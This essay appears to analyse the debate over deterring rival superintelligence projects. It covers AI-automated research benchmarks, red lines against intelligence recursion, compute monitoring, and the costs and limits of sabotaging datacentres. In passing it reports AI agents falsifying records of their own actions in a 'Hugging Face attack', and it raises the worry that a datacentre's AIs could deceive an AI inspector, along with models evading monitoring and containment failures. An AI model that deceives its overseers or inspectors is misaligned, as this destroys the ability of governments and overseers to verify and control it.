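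Those decisions call for research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the last two. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The eight tasks include selecting training data and protecting models against hostile prompts, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

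Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task. They took the best human attempt as the baseline and asked how much computing a model needed to match it. A model that reaches the expert's score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

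The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. A six-month lead used to mean using experimental computing about 1.35 times as effectively. At the newer rate it means using it about four times as effectively, so Khoja's effect is already visible on a small scale.

Other results from TasteVal point the other way. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. At that rate, answers improve by only about a third in six months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI examine 540 of the models' submissions for novelty. Many combined or modified published methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not require invention. When two models could not see how their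 answers would be scored, their multipliers fell by roughly half, although with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

Better research skills also don't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson splits the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. METR's findings at Anthropic convinced him that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain, because experiments need chips and a shortage could still slow progress. He thinks a runaway acceleration may or may not happen, but even without one, he expects progress to become two to three times faster if AI takes over AI research. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth 1 to 1.5 years of progress at the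 old pace, far less than the five years in the table.

### From better AI to better weapons

METR measured work on software and AI, as did Jaffe and Sherburn. Neither tested whether AI can design a weapon, let alone whether a country could build and use it. TasteVal scores most answers within ten minutes, on a task that fits on one chip, whereas engineers who want to find submarines have to test their sensors at sea, against crews who are trying to hide.

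Besides cyberweapons and ways of finding nuclear forces, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest possible weapons such as new drones, devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a "fog of war machine" that would fill an enemy's view of the battlefield with deceptions. They also allow for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any one weapon than on the ability to develop and field new ones faster than anyone else. This makes the argument harder to refute, because showing that one weapon would not work doesn't rule out the others. It also makes the argument depend on how quickly a country can turn ideas into equipment.

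Mazarr thinks this will be slow. Scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products, so many benefits of advanced AI will take years to arrive. He also doubts that great intelligence brings proportionate gains in fields like biology and strategic decision-making, where too many causes interact and chance plays a large part. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly describes competition with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, which won't end when the first artificial general intelligence is built.

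Suppose a new weapon normally takes four years to design and two years to test, build and deploy. If AI makes design ten times faster but the rest takes as long as before, the total drops from six years to about two years and five months. A country six months behind the leader, with equally good AI and factories, would field the weapon six months later. Faster design gets the weapon to both countries sooner, but it doesn't lengthen the time when only one of them has it.

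A six-month lead in superintelligence might not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. A state with superintelligence might do better, since it could keep producing new weapons while its rival was still copying the first.

Cyberweapons are the most plausible shortcut because they are software and need no factory. The leading state could use one to disable its rival's AI project, turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues similarly argued in an earlier essay that the first side to reach superintelligence could prevent the other from attacking its projects. A short lead could therefore be decisive if the leading state were willing to attack and the attack worked.

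### Whether nuclear forces would survive

A leading state could gain subnuclear dominance through a cyberattack on infrastructure, but a strategic monopoly requires much more, because the state has to be confident that its rival's nuclear forces can't retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think rivals could probably harden those forces enough to survive AI-enabled strikes and cyberattacks, and so keep a credible deterrent without leading in AI.

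Some invented numbers show how high the standard is. Suppose a country has 60 submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and each might carry several warheads. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying all 60. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each one, that rises only to about 55%.

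A missile shield might help the attacker by stopping the few warheads that were left. The weapons' chances of survival may also be linked, so an AI breakthrough might work against the whole force. A sensor that reveals one submarine would probably reveal others of the same design, and a flaw in the command network could disable every launcher at once. But the attacker could not rehearse against the real force without giving itself away, so its leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested system.

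*Superintelligence Strategy* itself gives reasons to doubt that superintelligence would give one state a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to intercept incoming missiles, and never achieved an impermeable shield. They also argue that AI often favours attackers, especially in biology and against infrastructure. If so, a country that had fallen behind in AI might still be able to do terrible damage in retaliation. Superintelligence might overcome these obstacles, but the METR and TasteVal results provide no evidence on whether it would.

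A state that expects to keep its nuclear deterrent may think it could survive domination by a rival, and then its case for sabotage depends on how likely the rival is to lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja avoid this result by treating a superintelligent rival as a threat to a state's existence, unlike traditional military disadvantages, which they call "costly but bearable." That is reasonable if the rival would gain a strategic monopoly. It is less clear for subnuclear dominance, although a country whose power grid had been destroyed might also consider its existence threatened.

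Governments will act on their beliefs about whether one state's superintelligence would be decisive, and those beliefs may be wrong. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden, decisive advantage might be tempted to attack. But he says most reports on official thinking in China describe experts who see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

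## Red lines and the problem of seeing a rival's progress

A government that wants to deter a rival from pursuing superintelligence has to tell the rival which activity it will not accept and notice if the rival continues. David Abecassis of MIRI sets three tests for a red line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

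An invasion of Taiwan meets all three conditions. China could not take the island by force without a large attack, everyone would see it, and both governments know that this is the act the United States wants to prevent, even though Washington leaves its response vague.

For AI, the main proposed red line is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI without human help, disrupting it would clearly be justified. This red line is easy to state, but it is hard to decide what counts as crossing it and to detect a crossing from another country.

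### How much autonomy makes a recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as "fully autonomous", but a project could get most of the benefit without full autonomy. If AI does nine-tenths of the work almost instantly and people do the last tenth at their usual pace, research goes nearly ten times as fast, which is the speedup the paper uses to illustrate a recursion. A laboratory could keep a few hundred people approving experiments and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous.

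METR (2026) raised a similar problem in its May review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it. So recursion does not clearly pass the first test.

Abecassis compares the problem to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes many steps, each too small to justify a response. AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so there may be no single day when a rival could announce that the line had been crossed.

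Even people with inside access disagree about how far a lab has progressed. Much of the evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Karthik Tadepalli used the same findings to estimate that the share was below half.

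The disagreement is about computing. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that those chips account for some of the acceleration. In its model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. If two careful readers of the same report can differ this much, an intelligence agency working from intercepted messages and satellite photographs will struggle to tell whether a rival's research is 70% or 95% automated.

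Some benchmarks also test directly whether AI can improve AI. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) gave 13 leading models 45 tasks from AI research and development. Each task starts with a working baseline, and a model is scored on how much of the gap between that baseline and the best possible result it closes. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%. On tasks about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. These results are useful evidence, but nobody knows what score would show that it had arrived, especially since the best possible result on some tasks is a perfect score that no researcher could reach.

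### How much warning a rival would have

Abecassis thinks that the moment a rival starts an unmistakable recursion is the latest anyone could respond. He worries about the short "breakout" distance between an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, and a decisive one, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises the same concern in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He doubts that espionage and inspections could keep up with a breakthrough that unfolded in days.

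Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion lasting months or years would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. Experiments need computing time, which makes their timeline more plausible than one of days. But a few months is not long for a government. If spies took three months to notice a tenfold speedup and officials took another month to decide what to do, the rival would already have made more than three years of progress at the old pace. A slower recursion would give a state more time to respond, but it would also look more like ordinary AI-assisted research, so the state might need longer to be sure it was happening.

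### Drawing the line earlier

One way to gain time is to draw the line at an ability that would make a recursion possible. Abecassis sees several difficulties with this. A developer can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming in general is also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also extend a finished model's abilities with further training, or with software that lets it use tools and work for longer.

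A list of forbidden abilities can also go out of date quickly. By Abecassis's account, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names expert-level virology as a "critical capability". Yet some AI systems already beat experts on many virology tests when the paper appeared. States would arguably have already crossed a red line set at that ability.

Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in the datacentres that frontier AI requires. Both are physical and come well before a dangerous model exists. The next table applies his tests to these options and to a limit on the size of a single training run.

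| Red line | Could a state build superintelligence without crossing it? | Could a rival monitor it? | Is it easy to state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Perhaps, if people still did part of the research | Mostly from inside the project | Yes, but "fully autonomous" is open to dispute |
| Training run above a set size | More easily as methods improve | Partly, since chips in training and in ordinary use look alike from outside | Yes, as a number |
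| Large concentration of chips | With difficulty, by spreading the work over many sites | Yes for big sites, less so for small ones | Yes, as a number |
| Advanced chip production | Yes, if it already had enough chips | Yes, because few factories can make them | Yes |

Earlier red lines are easier to monitor, but they forbid much more. Abecassis acknowledges that his version would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits. A government might accept a ban on recursion because it would give up little that it is doing today, whereas a ban on large datacentres would require it to give up an industry.

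### What chips reveal about progress

Any red line based on computing depends on computing being a good guide to capability. Hendrycks and colleagues made a strong case for this in 2025, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing used for a model and its benchmark results. Arnold objected that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much as the chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than comparable American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

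In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that support Arnold. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of those models set new performance records.

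If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site needs about 40 megawatts. Many large datacentres draw that much, so this one would be hard to pick out from the air.

The day after Kaplan's post, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing. In a good reply, another user, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest. He guesses that a model like Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods would cut this to about 10²⁶. On that guess, a rival could still set a limit that caught the most dangerous models, but would have to keep lowering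 it. A model that once needed 87,000 chips for 100 days would now need 29,000, and another gain of the same size would bring the number below 10,000.

Kaplan's figures are a weaker objection to limiting a country's or company's total stock of chips. A recursion needs chips to run thousands of AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train the final model. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Tadepalli's model gives it almost as much weight as labour. Abecassis's proposal to monitor large concentrations of computing power is therefore more defensible than a threshold for any single training run.

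### What the public models leave out

A rival can learn a good deal by testing the AI models that companies sell, but those are no longer the companies' best. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A chart that Anthropic published with Kaplan's post includes three internal models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

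So a government that judged the United States by its public models would underestimate American progress. The gap between public and internal models may widen, because some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use for safety reasons, since the models have been hard to control in tests. Foreign governments would then have to learn about the best models from spies or from whatever the companies chose to publish.

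The same episode suggests that American companies are bad at keeping secrets. If two dozen people will describe internal models to a journalist, a foreign intelligence service can probably find out more. The Chinese report on Anthropic's chart appeared within a day. Arnold thinks China has the easier task overall, since security at Western laboratories is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own people closely. American agencies can learn something from the models that Chinese companies release openly, but leading Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate.

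The number of laboratories makes monitoring harder for both sides. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and allied countries have others. A spy agency could follow the three best-known companies closely and still miss a breakthrough at a fourth. A state could also plant false information to make itself look further behind than it was.

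### When most alarms are false

An intelligence agency can raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles high-end chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and that Washington mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and leave the United States unprepared.

If real bids are rare, even a good agency will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of suspected projects are real bids. The agency raises the alarm over 80% of the real ones and, by mistake, over 10% of the rest. The chance that an alarm is real is

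(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

Out of 1,000 suspected projects, 50 are real and the agency catches 40 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms among the other 950. The table shows how different improvements would help.

| Change | Real bids caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The agency finds every real bid | 50 | 95 | 34% |
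| False-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% | 40 | about 10 | 81% |
| A second check, equally accurate, must agree | 32 | about 10 | 77% |

Finding more of the real bids barely helps, because the false alarms still outnumber them. Ruling out innocent projects, which is the purpose of inspections, helps a great deal. However, with this second check the agency misses 18 real bids instead of ten. The check also works this well only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but a rival that has disguised a project from satellites has presumably planned for inspectors too.

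These rates are invented, and no agency has a record of confirmed bids to estimate them from. For the leading American companies, 5% may be far too low. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If half of the suspected projects were real, the same agency's alarms would be right 89% of the time. A foreign government would then have little doubt about what these companies intended, and would mainly need to know when they were about to succeed.

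A state should also respond differently when an alarm is doubtful. In the earlier example, sabotage prevented 15 units of harm to the saboteur and caused it 10. If the alarm has only about a 30% chance of being real, the expected benefit falls to about 4.4 units, and the operation is no longer worthwhile. Quiet sabotage that causes the saboteur one unit of harm still is. With poor intelligence, a frightened government might launch airstrikes anyway. A government that weighed its interests calmly would avoid them but might routinely interfere with rival projects, and 95 of the 135 projects it interfered with would be false alarms.

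### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws also use words like "reasonable", which influence people's behaviour without a precise definition. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to be useful. They want states to start with a rough line, keep talking about how they would respond to particular developments, and use mild sabotage as a warning if talking fails.

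This is good reason to think that a state can deter a rival without publishing an exact threshold. Vagueness can even discourage salami slicing, because a rival that does not know where the line is may stay well away from it.

But it's a weaker answer to the problem of observation. If hackers shut down the American power grid, everybody would know and only the response would be uncertain, whereas a rival might not know that a recursion had happened. The comparison with the law has a similar weakness, because a court can hear the evidence and decide what is reasonable, but two governments that disagree about how autonomous a laboratory has become have no court to go to. Mild sabotage might not settle the matter either. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some methods precisely because the victim may mistake them for ordinary faults, such as a broken cooling pump, and in that case the sabotage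 would not communicate much of a warning.

Vague lines therefore depend on good information, which the threatening state may not have.

### What inspectors could check

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states to reveal some of that information, because a state that fears for its datacentres has a reason to let inspectors in and prove that the sites are harmless. They cite as a model the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

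Abecassis considers this circular. The threat is supposed to produce transparency, but a state needs transparency to know when to carry out the threat. He thinks the threatening state would therefore have to target something else, such as a harmless AI project or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. States tend to resist such blackmail, and the threatening state would have reason to distrust any information it obtained this way.

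A possible way out of this circle is for a state to threaten any datacentre above a certain size that refuses inspection. Satellites can already find large datacentres and refusal is easy to observe, so the state would not have to know what was going on inside. This is essentially one of Abecassis's earlier lines, with required inspection in place of a ban. Similarly, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion turns out to be too late a line, the same transparency measures could support earlier ones with wider safety margins.

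Inspectors would first want to know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras in datacentres and firmware that lets a chip prove its location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a signal from a known landmark within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, and using several landmarks narrows the position further. This is accurate enough to show which country a chip is in, which matters most for catching smugglers, but it does not show what the chip is doing. Other proposed firmware features would limit how chips can be used. They could prevent chips from connecting to others that are not on an approved list, or require permission before a chip made for serving customers starts training a model.

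Most of these ideas date from early 2025, and much of the work still remained to be done in the summer of 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

By November there was a detailed plan for checking how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs, along with the user, the type of chip and details such as the data. The company would sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version could not withstand companies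 with a strong motive to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

An error of 6% would be very good for most purposes, but it could still hide a lot of chips. A company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 if the error applied to all of them, about twice as many as it would need to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A hostile government would also be harder to audit than an American company under American law.

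Some companies have begun to share information about their work voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. The first measure is very close to what a red line on recursion would require. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access that its own risk assessors have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

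Inspectors would still need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures in response but showed that loss can be misleading. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of improvements from later training. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

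The most informative evidence is often also the most useful to a competitor. Anthropic had invited METR in, yet it redacted much of METR's report to avoid helping other AI developers. Arnold points out that a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so each side has reason to treat monitoring as hostile.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors as a way around this. An AI would examine code and commands inside the datacentre and report only whether the site was complying, so no human inspector would see the secrets. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Arnold objects that the tool may arrive only after AI has passed the thresholds it was meant to monitor. Both governments would also have to trust it. The host would suspect it of spying, while the other side would worry that the host had tampered with it or that the datacentre's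 own AIs had deceived it. That last worry is hard to dismiss after the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents falsified records of what they had done.

Without inspections, states have to track a rival's progress by spying, which works only if the rival's security is weak enough. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Security has to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. In 2025 they thought visibility was probably high, because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Since then, training has turned out to need less computing than outsiders thought, and the containment failures of 2026 have given companies strong reason to tighten their security.

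## What sabotage could achieve against an AI project

A state that knows what a rival is doing must also be able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from least to most forceful. A state would start with espionage and escalate only if the rival carried on.

| Rung | What a state does | What changes at this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns where the project is and how far it has got | The project suffers no damage yet |
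| Covert sabotage | Damages or slows the project in secret | The state does harm but can deny it |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts the project's computers or the systems they rely on | The victim knows that it is under attack |
| Physical attack | Damages or destroys datacentres | The state uses armed force on foreign soil |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | The rival stands to lose more than its AI project |

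In MIRI's essay, Abecassis says an escalation ladder gives the rival several chances to back down and lets a state that isn't sure a mild attack will work try one before considering anything worse. He adds that the top rung replaces denial with punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to stay well below that rung and think even physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

Some steps up the escalation ladder are much larger than others. States already hack each other routinely, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, but a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project would be far outside current norms. Delaney also lists killing researchers and using nuclear weapons. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. He thinks states are much less likely to use the more severe options, so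 the most damaging attacks are also the hardest to threaten convincingly.

### Why a large project is hard to protect

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state could shield a bid for superintelligence from a determined superpower. The datacentres are large and above ground, and no current defence would reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting them. A government could bury them, but the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Burying them also wouldn't protect against disloyal employees, cyberattacks or equipment that a rival had tampered with before delivery.

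The cost is less of an obstacle than it seemed in early 2025. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A government that believed its survival was at stake could spend as much.

A better argument against underground datacentres is the time they take to build. If an ordinary datacentre takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. Its chips might be several generations old by then, unless the builders kept changing the design, and a rival would have years to notice the digging and respond. However, a state could train models in ordinary datacentres while it digs, and save the bunker for the last and most dangerous stage.

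In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, Khoja wrote that states can already cripple any AI project that needs vast, centralised computing, and that all current large-scale development is open to severe disruption. He acknowledged that this could change if AI came to need fewer chips or if developers spread them out.

### Keeping datacentres vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. They advise building large AI datacentres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They also want rivals to agree not to harden these sites, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. Khoja suggested that states might even agree to keep their computing centralised after the technology no longer required it.

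In the saboteur's calculation from earlier, *K* is the cost of an attack and *r* is the fraction by which it cuts the rival's chance of success. Remote siting lowers *K* and a ban on hardening keeps *r* high, so together they make the threat of sabotage easier to believe.

Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from other critical military and civilian infrastructure. This would be difficult today because companies often use the same datacentres to train models, serve customers and run other people's software. A government would have to persuade them to build specialised sites in the desert and leave those sites exposed.

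Researchers at RAND instead recommend protecting AI infrastructure against sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure, and to build in spare capacity, so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also call for a more resilient AI ecosystem. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War, but they reach the opposite conclusion about protecting datacentres.

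Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Mazarr about whether an AI project corresponds to a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it like a missile shield, so protecting it makes other states less safe. Mazarr treats it more like the missiles that have to survive a first strike. Both comparisons have some truth, since an advanced AI might help a country defend itself and also disarm its rivals.

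### How much time an attack would cost

Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and watch its performance closely, so they can go back to the last good copy. Suppose sabotage begins on day 40 of a 100-day run and the engineers notice on day 50. They lose ten days of training, and if they need another two weeks to find and fix the cause, the run finishes 24 days late.

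A saboteur who wanted more than that would have to keep attacking. If a similar attack succeeded every 60 days, the project would lose 24 days each time and run at 60% of its normal speed, so a year's work would take 20 months. To stop the project altogether, the attacks would have to come every 24 days, before the developer had recovered from the previous one. Each attack would also reveal a weakness for the developer to fix, so later attacks would probably be harder.

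Destroying hardware does more lasting damage. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Abecassis estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects AI chips to be a harder target, because they are spread over many sites, differ in design and belong to different organisations. Operators who noticed an attack could also limit the damage by switching off the power.

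The next table shows how long a project with 12 months of work left would take to finish after losing some of its chips. It assumes that the speed of the work is proportional to the number of chips and that the developer cannot replace the lost ones.

| Share of chips lost | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 33% | 18 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
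| 90% | 120 months | 9 years |

An attack as limited as Stuxnet would delay the project by about six weeks. The saboteur would have to destroy about a third of the chips to erase a six-month lead, and only near-total destruction would come close to stopping the work. These figures overstate the delay, because a real developer would buy or borrow more chips and could give the sabotaged project priority over its other work.

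Stuxnet is an imperfect guide in other ways too. Centrifuges can run separately, so losing a tenth of them leaves the rest working, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together. A small amount of damage could stop the whole run until engineers found it and worked around it. But they could then restart from a saved copy, and developers already deal with chips that fail on their own.

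Sabotage could also delay a project by making people distrust the result. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use the model for sensitive military work. This would especially hurt a state that wanted superintelligence for domination. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that doubts about a system can delay a leading laboratory even when its hardware is intact, although those doubts were about its own agents.

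### What exercises and forecasts suggest

Some evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. Abecassis says that in two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

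Abecassis calls this a limited sample. A more basic weakness is that nobody in the room knows how well sabotage would work against a frontier project, so the facilitator has to guess. If the rules set the delay from a cyberattack at two months, it will be two months in every game. The exercises are better evidence of how players behave, and they suggest that people in these roles readily turn to covert sabotage and continue their own projects when they are sabotaged themselves.

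Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will work roughly as described, by multiplying three probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

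Multiplying the first two numbers gives 42%, which on Delaney's definitions is the chance that China both fears disempowerment and imposes a six-month delay, whatever the Americans do next. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they show that someone can think sabotage is quite likely to cause a serious delay and still doubt that the whole arrangement will work.

A delay is worth less to the saboteur than the earlier calculation assumed. In that example, sabotage cut the rival's chance of building superintelligence by half. But a rival that succeeds a year late has still succeeded, so *r* may be close to zero unless the saboteur uses the year to catch up or negotiate. With a 30% chance of success and harms of 100 units, sabotage avoids 30 × *r* units of harm:

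- A quiet operation that costs 1 unit is worthwhile if *r* is above about 3%.
- An operation that costs 10 units needs an *r* above about 33%.
- An airstrike that costs 40 units is not worthwhile even if it is certain to end the project.

With these numbers, a state would have reason to keep interfering quietly, even if that achieved little, but no reason to bomb anything. The result would resemble the tabletop games. An airstrike would make sense only if the rival were much closer to success, or if the harms were far greater than 100 units, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe they are. Whether the prospect of delay would deter a rival in the first place is a separate question.

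### How many targets there would be

The strongest sabotage would be a physical attack on many datacentres at once. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He was restating one of the main objections to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

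Whether a state would need to hit hundreds of targets depends on what it is trying to stop. One company's project might depend on a handful of very large sites, and Delaney accepts that computing is currently centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. But the company could move its saved models to other datacentres, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, and the government could give it chips that belonged to somebody else. An attack that ended one company's project would also leave the other American laboratories working, and they would be on guard.

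So the RAND objection is much stronger against a plan to halt a country's AI development than against a plan to delay its leading project. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly need sabotage to cause a delay, provided that the attacker can repeat the sabotage or use the delay to reach an agreement.

### The attacks on datacentres in the Gulf

In 2026, states attacked large commercial datacentres during a war. The United States and Israel had been bombing Iran since February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two datacentres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

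Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which assesses datacentre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. Smaller digital infrastructure had been attacked before, and The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* places the Gulf strikes in a pattern that began with Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2022. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites the nonprofit Holistic Resilience as reporting that American and Israeli strikes also hit at least two datacentres in Tehran, though there is less evidence about those.

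Some users recovered quickly. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports that the taxi and delivery company Careem had fully restored its services 48 hours later, while two large banks had intermittent failures in their mobile and phone banking.

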